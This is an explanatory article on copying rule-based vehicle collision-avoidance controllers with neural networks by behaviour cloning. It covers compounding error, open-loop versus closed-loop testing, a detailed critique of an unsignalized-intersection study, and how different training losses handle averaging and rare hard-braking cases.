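# Copying a rule-based collision-avoidance controller with a neural network: action-loss training, compounding error and failures outside the demonstrated states

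## What it means to copy a driving rule with a neural network

A collision-avoidance controller is software that turns a traffic situation into a driving command, such as an acceleration or a steering angle, to keep the vehicle from hitting anything. Engineers have long written such controllers by hand, as formulas and if-then rules over distances and speeds. To copy a hand-written rule with a neural network, they run the rule, record each situation and the command the rule gave, and adjust the network until its commands match the recorded ones. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, usually called behaviour cloning.

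A network can match the rule very closely on recorded data and still crash. The recordings contain only situations that arose while the rule controlled the car. Once the network is in control, its small errors move the car into other situations, where nobody has compared its commands with the rule's.

### One car following another

In this example, a car follows another in a single lane, and its controller operates only the accelerator and the brake. The state at any moment consists of the gap g to the car ahead, the following car's own speed v, and the lead car's speed u. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), defines a state as the smallest set of variables that determines how the system will evolve, given the inputs from now on and regardless of what happened before. The three variables meet this definition as long as the lead car's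 future speed is treated as an outside input. A controller that reacts to the lead car's braking needs that car's acceleration as a fourth variable.

The controller's output is the action, here an acceleration in metres per second squared, negative for braking. A policy is any mapping from states to actions, whether somebody wrote it or a network learned it. An invented but reasonable hand-written policy for this task would be:

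a = 0.1 × (g − 5 − 1.5v) + 0.5 × (u − v), clipped to the range −3 to +3

The first term steers the gap towards 5 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds, and the second steers the car's speed towards the lead car's. Suppose the gap is 30 m, the car's speed is 20 m/s and the lead car's is 18 m/s. The time headway (gap divided by the car's own speed) is then 1.5 seconds, and the time to collision (gap divided by closing speed) is 15 seconds. The formula gives an acceleration of −1.5 m/s², which is gentle braking. A tenth of a second later, the car's speed is 19.85 m/s, the gap is 29.81 m, and the formula gives −1.42 m/s². This cycle of state, action and new state repeats ten times a second, so a one-minute drive has a horizon T of 600 decisions.

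In the vocabulary of imitation learning the formula is the expert, meaning the driver that somebody wants to copy, and the network is the learner. Behaviour cloning then goes as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the engineers save every pair of state s and action a. The saved states are the demonstrated states.
2. The network, written π with adjustable weights θ, computes its own action π(s) for each saved state.
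3. The training program averages the squared differences over all M pairs: L(θ) = (1/M) × Σ (π(s) − a)². This average is the action loss.
4. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats on small random batches until L stops falling.

Copying a driving rule with a neural network is ordinary supervised learning, which is how *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents it. The loss has no terms for the gap, collisions or the next state.

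### Open loop and closed loop

Testing the learner on recorded states is called open-loop testing. Suppose the network outputs −1.3 in the state above, where the rule gave −1.5. The squared error is 0.04, but the error doesn't affect the next test state, which comes from the recording.

In closed loop, the network's action moves the car. After one step, the copy is travelling 0.02 m/s faster than it would under the rule, a negligible difference. Even if it braked 0.2 m/s² too weakly in every state, it would settle only two metres closer to the car ahead, because the rest of the formula would still correct the gap. But the error can grow larger than that. If the rule never let the gap fall below 20 m at this speed, the training data contain no examples at 15 m, and the network has to extrapolate there. It may brake far too little, which shortens the gap further and takes the car into states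 even less like the recorded ones.

Distribution shift is the difference between the states seen in training and the states encountered in use. Compounding error is the growth of small action errors, because each one moves the car to a state where the next error is larger. Santana lists several things that can start this process, including a network too small to represent the expert, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors and delays in the controls. In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021), a network trained to copy recorded highway driving drifted out of its lane after a few seconds in control.

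Open-loop and closed-loop scores can rank two copies in opposite orders. *PlanNetX* (Hoffmann, Fernandez Clausen and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks trained to copy an optimising controller that follows a lead car. One learned to reproduce the controller's first command by plain behaviour cloning. The other learned to produce commands whose resulting positions and speeds matched the controller's plan over 30 steps. On held-out test states, the cloned network had a mean squared action error of 0.66, against 107.68 for the plan-matching network. But in 1,540 closed-loop simulations, the plan-matching network stayed closer to the original controller's path, with an average deviation of 0.24 m against 0.65 m for the clone.

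The action in this study is the snap, the second time derivative of acceleration. The original controller sometimes flipped the snap between extremes, so a network's commands could differ greatly from the controller's and still put the car in nearly the same place. However, the scenarios lasted only about 6.5 seconds on average, which left little time for errors to compound in either network.

### Why copy a rule that already exists

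One reason to copy a rule with a network is to change its inputs. A rule in a simulator reads exact positions and speeds from the program's memory, but a real car has cameras. A network can learn to produce the rule's actions from images. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Chen and colleagues did this in two stages. First, a network with access to the simulator's true road map copied the simulator's autopilot. That network then taught a second one, which had only camera images, by correcting it while it drove. The second network drove far better than one trained directly on the autopilot's recordings.

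Speed is the oldest documented reason for copying a controller with a neural network, and it comes from model predictive control. A model predictive controller predicts the vehicle's motion some steps ahead, searches for the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective function while respecting limits such as a minimum gap, applies only the first command, and then searches again. The search may take too long on a vehicle's computer. A network replaces it with a few matrix multiplications. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) credits Parisini and Zoppoli with first proposing the idea, in 1995.

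A cloned network can be much faster than the optimiser it copies. The optimiser that Hoffmann and colleagues copied took 6.44 milliseconds per decision, and their network took 0.06. For a small balancing robot, *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) reports several hundred milliseconds for the optimiser on a desktop computer and under 0.3 milliseconds for the network on the robot itself. The network can also be small. The Mini Wheelbot's had four layers of 100 neurons, and *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control for an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) reports that a very small network reproduced its controller with great precision.

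Some recent designs copy only part of the controller's behaviour. *ZipMPC* (2025) uses imitation to make an optimiser that plans a short way ahead behave close to one that plans much further, with roughly the running time of the short-range one. In *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained a network to copy only the choice of side on which to pass each obstacle. Four obstacles give sixteen combinations of left and right, and their expert solves an optimisation problem for each. The network outputs one combination, and the controller solves the problems for that combination and the one it used a moment before.

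In 100 simulated runs, this approach took 18.6 milliseconds per step on one processor thread, while the expert took 35.5 on sixteen threads. It reached 93% of the expert's success rate. The speed-up is much smaller than a hundredfold, but every command sent to the vehicle still comes from an optimiser with collision constraints, so a bad network output leads to a poor choice of side rather than an arbitrary acceleration.

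Another motive is smoother driving. Hand-written rules are full of thresholds, and the ride is unpleasant when a command jumps as a number crosses one. In *Density-Aware Federated Imitation Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Unsignalized Intersection*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) copied a set of collision-avoidance rules for junctions without traffic lights. They reported 55.71% less discomfort, measured as squared jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) summed over each vehicle's trip. The journal version, *A Traffic-Aware Federated Imitation Learning Framework for Motion Control at Unsignalized Intersections* (2021), also attributes the rules' harshness to thresholds.

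A network with a continuous output would soften a rule's abrupt changes. If a rule jumps from no braking to full braking at a gap of 20 m, the network has to pass through the values in between. It starts to brake a little early, and just inside 20 m it brakes less than the rule does. This weaker braking is not necessarily an improvement. In one set of the preprint's experiments, where training discarded between 1% and 10% of the recorded examples, the network driving alone had collision rates of 36% to 44%. A low discomfort score is therefore no evidence that the network has learned to avoid collisions as well as the rule does.

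Finally, a copy can serve as a starting point for further training. Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, begins badly when early actions are random and rewards are rare. A network that already drives roughly like the rule skips that phase. *Pre-training with asynchronous supervised learning for reinforcement learning based autonomous driving* (2021) applies this approach to driving. This is the least supported of the four motives here, because pre-training works the same way whether the demonstrations come from a rule or a person.

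### A rule or a person as the expert

Most work on imitation in driving has copied people. A rule, by contrast, can be evaluated in any state with very little computation, even if no car has ever been in that state. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 100,000 training states at random from the permitted range of speeds and accelerations, discarded those in which a crash was already unavoidable, and used the optimiser to compute the right plan for each of the rest. The Mini Wheelbot's training set paired 3.5 million random states with the optimiser's outputs.

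No human driver could supply data like that. To find out what a person does four metres behind a lorry at 30 m/s, somebody has to put them in that situation, or show them a frozen scene and ask for an acceleration in metres per second squared. Tampuu and colleagues note that keeping an expert in the loop is expensive and that the number of ways to fail is unlimited. With a rule as the expert, labelling takes only computing time, which makes methods such as DAgger (dataset aggregation, where the expert labels states that the learner's own driving reached) much more practical. A fixed formula also gives the same action every time in the same state, while people hesitate and overshoot.

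Human drivers handle a great many situations using judgement that nobody has written down. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street, a driver slows because a child may be running after it. On a motorway, braking hard may be the more dangerous choice. For a rule-based system to behave this way, one group of engineers must decide that balls are worth detecting, and another must give the ball a different weight in each setting.

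A rule's performance depends on its design, and it may fail outside the conditions its designers had in mind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) describes a cautious rule for junctions, in which a stopped car crosses only if its time to collision with the other vehicles exceeds a threshold. The calculation assumes that those vehicles accelerate as hard as they can. This design makes the rule collision-free "under perfect observations", which no real sensor provides.

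*Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2021) reports a much worse case. At a simulated junction with many people on foot, its rule-based driver hit pedestrians in 62% of episodes in one experiment and 64% in another. Four learned drivers had collisions in 0% to 6% of episodes in the first experiment. The rule was a baseline to beat, so it is probably not the best anyone could write. Still, a network that copied it perfectly would have an action loss of zero and hit just as many pedestrians.

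### From ALVINN to simulator experts

ALVINN, the first well-known network to drive by imitation, copied a human driver. Dean Pomerleau built it in the late 1980s as a shallow network that took camera and radar images and output a steering angle, and it steered a test vehicle called NAVLAB along public roads. Its weakness, which became a standard example in the field, was that the recordings contained no instance of a car recovering from the edge of the lane, because a competent driver stays near the middle. To supply such examples, the training program shifted and rotated camera images so that the car appeared to have wandered, and paired each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back. NVIDIA did much the same decades later with a far larger network on a commercial vehicle. According to Tampuu and colleagues, such artificial deviations were enough for lane-keeping, but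 rarer and more complicated traffic was still difficult for imitation in 2020.

From the mid-1990s, control engineers worked on copying algorithms with neural networks. Parisini and Zoppoli proposed a network copy of a predictive controller in 1995, and Ortega and Camacho tested one on a robot in 1996.

Rule-based drivers became common in traffic simulators, at first only to provide traffic. The intelligent driver model, a car-following formula published in 2000, generates the lead cars' motion in the tests by Hoffmann and colleagues. In the 2019 junction study, it drives the other cars and also serves as the baseline. A program can read out every action of a rule-based driver in a simulator, which makes the driver easy to use as a teacher, as Chen and colleagues did with their autopilot.

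Researchers still commonly use algorithms as experts in late 2026. Gammelli and colleagues list existing control policies and human operators as normal sources of demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues train on an optimiser's decisions. The expert can even be too slow to run on the vehicle. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) trains a controller to drive laps around obstacles, using an expert that takes about half a second to two seconds per step, depending on how far ahead it plans. This expert is used only offline, to produce training targets.

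## An intersection rule copied from start to finish

This section follows the intersection study by Wu and colleagues in full because their paper gives the rule's formula, nearly all its constants, the network, the training loss and the crash counts. They wrote a simulator in Python in which four single lanes, each 150 m long, meet without traffic lights, and every car drives straight across. Cars enter at random moments at 10 m/s and then stay between 6 and 13 m/s, so none can stop. Each car sets its acceleration ten times a second, to a value between −3 and +3 m/s². At the reported average speed of about 12 m/s, a crossing takes roughly twelve seconds, or 120 decisions.

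In the simulator, every car knows the others' positions, speeds and accelerations exactly and without delay. No message gets lost, and each car carries out its command precisely. There are no pedestrians or human drivers. A crash therefore suggests a fault in the driving policy. Because a real junction lacks these conditions, a crash-free run is weak evidence that the policy would be safe there.

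### Turning a crossing into a queue

The rule treats the crossing as a car-following problem. It gives each car a virtual lane along the car's own path and places the cars from the crossing roads in that lane, each at its own distance from the conflict point, where the two paths cross. If car A is 40 m short of the conflict point and car B, coming from the side, is 34 m short of it, B appears 6 m ahead of A in A's virtual lane. A then has to keep its distance from B as if they were on the same road.

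The rule and its constants come from an earlier paper by the same group, *A Multi-intersection Vehicular Cooperative Control based on End-Edge-Cloud Computing* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2020). That paper used the rule as each car's last defence against collisions, underneath a learned system that coordinated traffic. Virtual lanes were already common by then. *Coordinated Formation Control for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles in Multiple Traffic Scenarios* (2020) describes the projection as a well-known method for ramps and intersections, and measures each car's distance to the centre of the intersection instead of to a conflict point.

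The virtual lane can make a car brake when no collision would occur. Suppose A travels at 13 m/s and B at 7 m/s. After one second, A catches up with B's projected position, so the rule makes A brake. But the cars are on different roads, and both are still 27 m from the conflict point. If they held their speeds, A would reach that point 3.1 seconds from the start and B 4.9 seconds from the start, so they would not touch.

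### Three safety values and one acceleration

On the virtual lane, the rule computes three safety values, with higher numbers for safer situations. With the study's constants filled in, they are:

- space value = ln((d/10)^10) = 10 × ln(d/10), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest car, ahead or behind
- time value = −(1.5 / tanh t)² if the time to collision t with the nearest car is between 0 and 1 second, and +2 otherwise (tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as t grows)
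- acceleration value = 0.2 × a_f × ln(min(d_f/d_0, 1.5)^12), where d_f is the distance to the car in front, a_f is that car's acceleration and d_0 is a threshold distance

The rule adds the three values, clips the sum to the range −20 to +20 and divides it by 3 to get an acceleration in m/s². The clipping has little effect in practice because a sum of −20 would mean braking at 6.67 m/s², and the car already reaches its own limit of 3 m/s² at a sum of −9.

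The example below omits the acceleration value because the paper's table of constants has no number for d_0. It assumes natural logarithms because "log" appears in the paper without a base.

Car A is 6 m behind B's projected position, so the space value is 10 × ln 0.6 = −5.11. While the time to collision is above 1 second, the time value is +2, so the sum is −3.11 and the command is −1.04 m/s², which is moderate braking. Just below 1 second, the time value is −(1.5/0.762)² = −3.88. The sum drops to −8.99 and the command to −3.00 m/s², the hardest braking the car can do. At a gap of 6 m, an increase in closing speed from 5.9 to 6.1 m/s is enough to bring the time to collision below 1 second.

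The size of the jump is (2 + 3.88)/3 = 1.96 m/s², whatever the base of the logarithm. Over one 0.1-second step, that is a jerk of 19.6 m/s³, and its square, 384, goes into the study's discomfort score. All speeds in this simulator lie between 6 and 13 m/s, so two cars cannot close at more than 7 m/s. The jump therefore occurs only at gaps under 7 m, which are rare in sparse traffic.

While the time to collision is above 1 second, the command changes smoothly with the gap. It is −2.39 m/s² at 4 m, zero at 8.2 m and +0.67 m/s² at 10 m. At gaps of about 20 m or more, the command is full acceleration, so a network trained on the rule has the same target output for all of them.

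### Oddities in the printed formula

The last step of the rule, equation 12 in the paper, depends on whether the nearer neighbour is in front or behind. As printed, the equation takes the absolute value of the result if the nearer car is in front, and keeps the sign if it is behind. This looks like a misprint that swaps the two conditions, because car A in the example would accelerate at 3 m/s² towards a car 6 m ahead and brake when another car closed in from behind. The example above assumes the conditions are exchanged, so that a car brakes for a near car ahead and pulls away from a near car behind.

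Jiang and colleagues printed the same condition a year earlier, so the error was probably copied from one paper to the other. The 2021 table of constants also still lists a "fusion factor" that only the 2020 system uses. The later journal version, *A Traffic-Aware Federated Imitation Learning Framework for Motion Control at Unsignalized Intersections*, reports that the hand-written rule avoided every collision at all traffic densities, which a rule that accelerated towards the nearest car ahead could hardly have done.

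The corrected rule still has another jump. A car with one neighbour 6 m ahead and another 6.1 m behind brakes at about 1 m/s². If the car behind becomes the nearer one, the command switches to about +1 m/s².

The acceleration value also behaves strangely at short range. When the lead car is closer than d_0, the logarithm is negative. If the lead car is braking, a_f is negative as well, so the product is positive and the situation counts as safer. At half of d_0, a lead car braking at 3 m/s² adds 4.99 to the sum and 1.66 m/s² to the command. If the simulator ran the formula as printed, a perfect copy of the controller would also brake less when a lead car at short range brakes hard.

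Hu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Platoon Control for Safe and Smooth Crossing at an Unsignalized Intersection*, wrote a controller whose avoidance term has no jump, so Wu and colleagues overstate the case when they call thresholds inevitable in hand-written rules. For the two cars about to enter the intersection, the term is R − s if their separation s is below a sensing distance R, and zero otherwise, so it grows steadily from zero as s falls below R. Hu, Pei and colleagues' safety proof covers a closed road with a single crossing and cars that begin close to their intended spacing. They also tested the controller in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator.

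A similar repair to the 2021 rule would add 5.88 to the time value below 1 second, so that it starts from +2 and the jump disappears. In the 6 m example, full braking would then begin at a time to collision of 0.52 seconds instead of 1 second. The repair takes one line and no network, but only a new simulation could show whether the repaired rule still prevents every collision.

### Training the copy

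The training is plain behaviour cloning, with the rule driving all the cars. Each recorded state contains 18 numbers, which give the position, speed and acceleration of the car itself and of the five nearest cars on its virtual lane. The cars send these states, paired with the rule's accelerations, to a server at their intersection.

The server trains the network on batches of 48 pairs, lowering the squared action loss in steps that shrink as training goes on. The loss settles after about 6,000 batches, or 288,000 sampled pairs.

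The network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, one output unit and fewer than 6,000 weights. A tanh function limits the output to between −1 and +1, and multiplying by 3 scales it to the car's acceleration range, so the network cannot command an acceleration the car can't produce.

The published procedure never puts the network in control while the cars collect data, so all the training states come from cars driven by the rule.

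Wu and colleagues trained separate networks at traffic densities of 300, 900, 1,500 and 2,100 cars per lane per hour. At the entry speed of 10 m/s, the average spacing within a lane is 120 m at the lowest density and 17 m at the highest. They tested each network at seven densities across the same range.

Two additions deal with privacy and data traffic. In federated averaging, each intersection trains its own network on its own recordings, and a central server averages the networks' parameters, so the recordings never leave the intersection. The server weights the four networks 1:3:5:7 in this average, in proportion to traffic density. In loss-based selection, each car compares the network's action with the rule's and uploads the example only if the squared difference exceeds a threshold.

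### Comfort and density

Wu and colleagues do not specify a traffic density for the network's 55.71% reduction in discomfort. Squared jerk is also an incomplete measure on its own, because a car that never changed its acceleration would get the best possible score, zero, even if it failed to avoid a collision.

Average speed hardly changed, and there was little room to improve it. When Jiang and colleagues had added a learned coordinator to the same rule in the 2020 system, traffic moved only about 2% faster, even at the highest density.

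A network trained at 300 cars per lane per hour had collisions when the researchers tested it in dense traffic. Wu and colleagues describe the collision rate as small, and report no such problem for the networks trained at higher densities. They attribute the collisions to sparse traffic having mostly large gaps, so that the network saw too few small ones. The rule's formula supports this explanation, because a network can learn only full acceleration from gaps above 20 m, and the jump in braking occurs only at gaps of 7 m or less.

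The reverse transfer reduced comfort rather than safety. According to the journal version, networks trained in dense traffic gave a rougher ride in sparse traffic than networks trained there.

Dense intersections remain hard for models trained only on recordings. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares open-loop and closed-loop training on data from a busy intersection in Frankfurt. When the car followed a single plan for six seconds, the open-loop model collided in 1.43% of runs. When the car replanned every half-second, that rate rose to 14.04%, compared with 5.81% for the closed-loop model. The experiment varied how often the car replanned, not traffic density, so it doesn't isolate the effect that Wu and colleagues describe. It does show that a model that rarely collides while following a single plan can collide far more often when it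 has to keep responding to the results of its own driving.

The density-weighted average of the four networks had up to 41.37% less discomfort than networks trained at a single density, and it drove without collisions or help from the rule. An average with equal weights did worse on safety, comfort and speed. These results are the study's best evidence that a network can take over the rule's collision avoidance. But the comparison did not include a network trained on the pooled recordings from all four intersections, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from averaging and how much from covering every density.

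### Collisions with and without the rule

The study also tests a blend, in which the car executes half the network's acceleration plus half the rule's:

a = ε × a_network + (1 − ε) × a_rule, with ε = 0.5

Wu and colleagues added the blend because a network driving alone had, in their words, "limited safety performance". Their Table III compares the two arrangements for networks trained with loss-based selection. The table below adds the reported savings in data traffic. The collision rate is the number of collisions divided by the number of cars.

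| Discard setting | Data traffic saved | Collision rate, network alone | Collision rate, blend | Discomfort, network alone | Discomfort, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44% | 36% | 0% | 21.55 | 137.15 |
| 2% | 1.65% | 39% | 0% | 13.08 | 113.23 |
| 5% | 5.6% | 44% | 0% | 11.11 | 108.83 |
| 10% | 12.80% | 42% | 0% | 23.85 | 130.83 |

The abstract states that the algorithm "obtains the ability to avoid collisions". The networks in this table avoided collisions only while the rule supplied half of every command. When they controlled the cars alone, there was more than one collision for every three cars. Wu and colleagues had excluded the runs whose loss failed to converge, so all four networks had passed the study's own test of successful training.

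At the lowest setting, the cars withheld only 0.44% of the data, about one example in 230. Losing so few examples is unlikely to turn a safe network into one with a 36% collision rate. These networks may have had a harder combination of training and test densities than the others, or ordinary training may give unreliable results from run to run. The table has no row for a network trained on all the examples, and it doesn't give the traffic densities or the number of repeated runs. The 36% to 44% therefore can't be taken as the method's general collision rate.

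Neither version of the paper defines a collision. Two cars can overlap on a virtual lane while they are still on different roads, and if the simulator counted such overlaps, some of the recorded collisions would have been harmless. The comparison with the blend would still hold, because the blend had no recorded collisions.

The blend was safe but less comfortable than the network alone, with 5.5 to 9.8 times the discomfort at nearly the same average speed. Halving the rule's command cuts the jump in acceleration from 1.96 to 0.98 m/s², which adds 96 to a car's squared jerk instead of 384. One such halved jump per crossing would roughly account for the blend's scores of 109 to 137. The table omits the rule's own score, so it doesn't show how much more comfortable the blend was than the rule.

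The zero collision rate in these runs does not guarantee that the blend will always prevent a collision. In the 6 m example, the rule commands −3 m/s². If the network commanded +3 m/s² at that moment, the blend would command zero, and the car would keep closing the gap. In the same study, Wu and colleagues applied the formula to a network trained by reinforcement learning, and collisions continued. The blend evidently works only when the network's errors are small enough for the rule to correct at half weight.

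### The published version

The journal version appeared in *Electronics* in December 2021, with a new title and one more author. It has the same table of collision rates, but adds the conclusion that discarding examples "did not lead to performance degradation". That is a fair reading of the results for the blend, but it is hard to reconcile with the collision rates of 36% to 44% for the network alone, because the same article presents ordinary imitation training as nearly free of collisions.

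The new abstract goes further than the old one, describing the averaged network as better than the rule at both comfort and collision avoidance. The comfort claim holds, but the network could at best equal the rule at collision avoidance, because the rule had no collisions at any density.

A rerun with nothing discarded, at stated densities and with several random starts, would answer most of these questions. For such work, the article refers readers to *TAFI-MC*, a public code repository by shogun2015 that has two commits and no documentation beyond the project's title.

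## What the action loss measures and what it misses

The action loss is the average squared error over the demonstrated states. Every recorded frame counts equally, whether the car was cruising on an empty road or braking hard behind a lorry. The direction of an error doesn't matter either, so braking 1 m/s² too weakly adds as much to the loss as braking 1 m/s² too hard.

### The lowest loss belongs to the average action

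Suppose that the network receives the same input in many training frames, but the expert's action differs from frame to frame, with mean m and variance V. If the network outputs y for that input, its average squared error there is

(y − m)² + V

The network can't change V, so the error is smallest when y = m. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore outputs the expert's mean action for each input, and training can't remove V from the loss.

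If the network receives the same numbers that the rule's hand-written formula uses, V is zero and the mean action is the rule's command. When the network's input is less precise than the rule's, the network averages over different commands. Suppose the rule brakes at −3 m/s² whenever the gap is under 20 m and otherwise holds its speed, while the network receives a gap reading with a standard error of 1 m. If all true gaps around 20 m are equally common, a reading of 21 m means a true gap below 20 m in 16% of cases, so the best output is −0.48 m/s². The best output is −1.5 m/s² at a reading of 20 m and −2.52 m/s² at 19 m, and the rule never gives any of these three commands.

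Even with perfect inputs, a network with a continuous output smooths out jumps such as the one in the intersection rule. Networks trained to copy human drivers lose detail in a similar way. In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, the trained network kept the driver's main pattern but lost the quick variations. The paper attributes this "averaging effect" to its squared loss.

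*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) shows the effect for a rule-based expert in the CARLA simulator. The expert picks one of four target speeds: 29 km/h for ordinary driving, 18 at junctions, 7 near pedestrians and 0 to stop. TransFuser, a network that copied it from camera images and laser scans, produced speeds across the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h. The intermediate speeds were sometimes useful. When a cyclist cut into its path, the car was already going slower than the expert's normal speed and stopped in time.

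### Passing on the left or the right

Averaging is more dangerous when the expert has two good options with a bad one between them. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, and the expert steers 10 degrees left in half the training frames and 10 degrees right in the other half. A network that always steers left avoids the obstacle and has a squared error of 0 in half the frames and 400 in the rest, for an average of 200. A network that steers straight ahead hits the obstacle, but its squared error is 100 in every frame, half the other network's average.

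A rule that always passes on the left can't cause this problem, but a rule may instead choose whichever side has a few centimetres more room. If the network's cameras can't resolve that difference, nearly identical images are paired with opposite commands. The same weakness affects testing. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists penalties on valid alternatives among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

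### Rare braking

Averaging over frames can also hide large errors in rare frames. In an invented example, network A is within 0.1 m/s² of the rule in 99.5% of frames but off by 3 m/s² in the 0.5% that need hard braking. Its loss is at most 0.995 × 0.1² + 0.005 × 3², or about 0.055. Network B is off by 0.3 m/s² in every frame, so its loss is higher, at 0.09.

A has the lower loss. But if hard braking means −3 m/s², A doesn't brake at all when the rule brakes hard, while B brakes at −2.7 m/s² or harder. From 20 m/s, the rule needs 67 m to stop and B needs at most 74 m.

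This problem gets worse as the avoidance rule gets better, because a rule that slows down early seldom has to brake hard, and its recordings contain almost no near-collisions. *LEAD* (2025), which trains copies of a rule-based driver, mentions a real-world dataset built around rare safety-critical events that make up under 0.03% of daily driving. If hard braking were that rare, A would still not brake, but its loss would fall to 0.013, a seventh of B's.

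Turns show the same pattern in milder form. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), only 5–6% of the data windows contained turns. Between the 10th and 50th passes through the training data, the loss on held-out recordings roughly halved, but the network's score for detecting turns, where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. By the end, its error on left turns was still about 2.6 times its error on straight roads.

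### Other ways to score the same action

A single ambiguous input is enough to compare the alternatives to squared error. Suppose that, in frames with nearly identical inputs, the rule holds its speed 60% of the time and brakes at −3 m/s² the other 40%. A perfectly trained network would then give these commands:

| Training loss and choice of output | Command |
|---|---|
| Squared error | −1.2 m/s² |
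| Absolute error | 0 |
| Action classes, most probable class | 0 |
| Action classes, probability-weighted average | −1.2 m/s² |
| Squared error, braking frames weighted threefold | −2.0 m/s² |
| Generative model, one random draw | 0 (60% of draws) or −3 m/s² (40%) |

Using absolute error instead of squared error changes the loss-minimising action from the mean to the median. With a 60:40 split between left and right, the median is one of the two real manoeuvres, which avoids the crash caused by averaging them. But the median also doesn't account for a hazard that is present in 40% of cases. Absolute error doesn't help with rare cases either. Networks A and B have absolute errors of 0.11 and 0.30, which puts A even further ahead than it was under squared error.

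Still, absolute error has worked better in practice. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained networks to copy the steering of an automated expert in the CARLA driving simulator. In a town and weather absent from training, a network trained on absolute error completed 52% of its trips, and one trained on squared error completed 20%. In the training town, they completed 96% and 84%, even though the network trained on absolute error had slightly higher squared error there.

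Classification divides the range of actions into bins and trains the network to give each bin a probability. The network can then represent "probably carry on, possibly stop" without blending the two, but the controller must still turn the probabilities into one command. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* compared two ways of doing this with the expert's four speeds. Taking the most probable speed led to 1.25 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, and taking the probability-weighted average led to 0.83. The average was safer for braking because it slows the car even when the chance of having to stop is only 40%. The older design without classes had fewer vehicle collisions than either version, at 0.70 per kilometre, but hit more fixed objects.

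Bins also lose precision. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) addresses this when copying PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with continuous target speeds. It splits each target speed between the two nearest of eight speed classes, so 3 m/s is labelled as 25% 0 m/s and 75% 4 m/s.

Weighting the rare frames more heavily in the loss directly compensates for their rarity. In the example with networks A and B, counting the hard-braking frames twice is enough to rank B ahead. If such frames make up 0.03% of the data, the weight has to be about 30. Codevilla and colleagues sorted their frames into eight bins by steering angle and sampled equally from each, which raised success in the new town from 36% to 56% while the squared error hardly changed.

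It is difficult to choose which frames should get the extra weight. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that weighting each speed class by its rarity made driving worse. The most common class, 0 m/s, received a weight of 0.29, compared with 4.76 for 16 m/s. The 0 m/s class included long waits at red lights, but also the moments when the expert stopped for pedestrians. Removing the weights raised the copy's driving score (the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or other infraction) from 82 to 85.

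Selecting frames by change worked better. This method kept every frame in which the target speed or planned direction had changed noticeably from the previous frame, plus 14% of the rest. It removed almost half the data without lowering the driving score.

Adding whole scenes of a rare type also helps, at least by open-loop measures. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a test on two kinds of merging and lane-change scenes that its network handled badly. Training on about four times as many examples of each, with the total amount of data unchanged, reduced the average error of the planned path by 33% in one kind of scene and 23% in the other.

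### Scoring a planned path

A network can also output planned positions for the next few seconds, and the loss can compare these with the expert's positions. This loss depends on the cumulative effect of the actions, so it can differ between two copies with the same action loss. For example, a copy that accelerates 0.3 m/s² too hard for three seconds ends up 1.35 m too far forward, but if the same error changes sign every tenth of a second, the car ends up less than 5 cm out.

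Distance from the expert's path still doesn't measure danger. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) give the example of merging left or right on a motorway. Both paths can be equally far from the recorded one even if only one of the two lanes has another car in it. A collision term would distinguish the two paths, but it would also change what the network learns from.

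Paths can also combine route and speed, which are better predicted separately. The TransFuser copy learned positions at fixed time intervals, which depend on both. It interpolated between the expert's speeds even though its loss was the absolute error, probably because the expert began to brake at different moments in similar scenes, so the positions were spread out and their median fell in between. When the car stands still, all the positions coincide and give no steering direction. The improved version in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* spaced the points by distance instead and predicted the speed separately, using classes.

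### Drawing an action from a distribution

Generative models represent the whole range of the expert's actions for a given input. A mixture model does this with a few candidate actions, each with its own probability and spread. To train a diffusion model, the program adds a known amount of random noise to the expert's action, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action and the scene. To drive, the network starts from pure noise and removes its predicted noise step by step until an action remains. One sample of starting noise may lead to a pass on the left and another to a pass on the right, with no actions in between.

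Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, combined this method with ordinary behaviour cloning. Their network has a shared image-processing part that feeds two branches, one for diffusion and one that predicts the expert's action directly. The training loss is

L = α × (squared action error) + (1 − α) × (squared noise error)

with α either fixed at 0.3 or falling from 1 towards 0.01 during training. The direct branch serves only to improve the shared part, and they remove it before driving.

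The paper's simplest test was designed to have several correct answers. Each image showed one or more toys, and any point on any toy counted as correct. On average, squared-error cloning missed the nearest toy by 4.02 units, plain diffusion by 0.68 and the combined method by 0.61.

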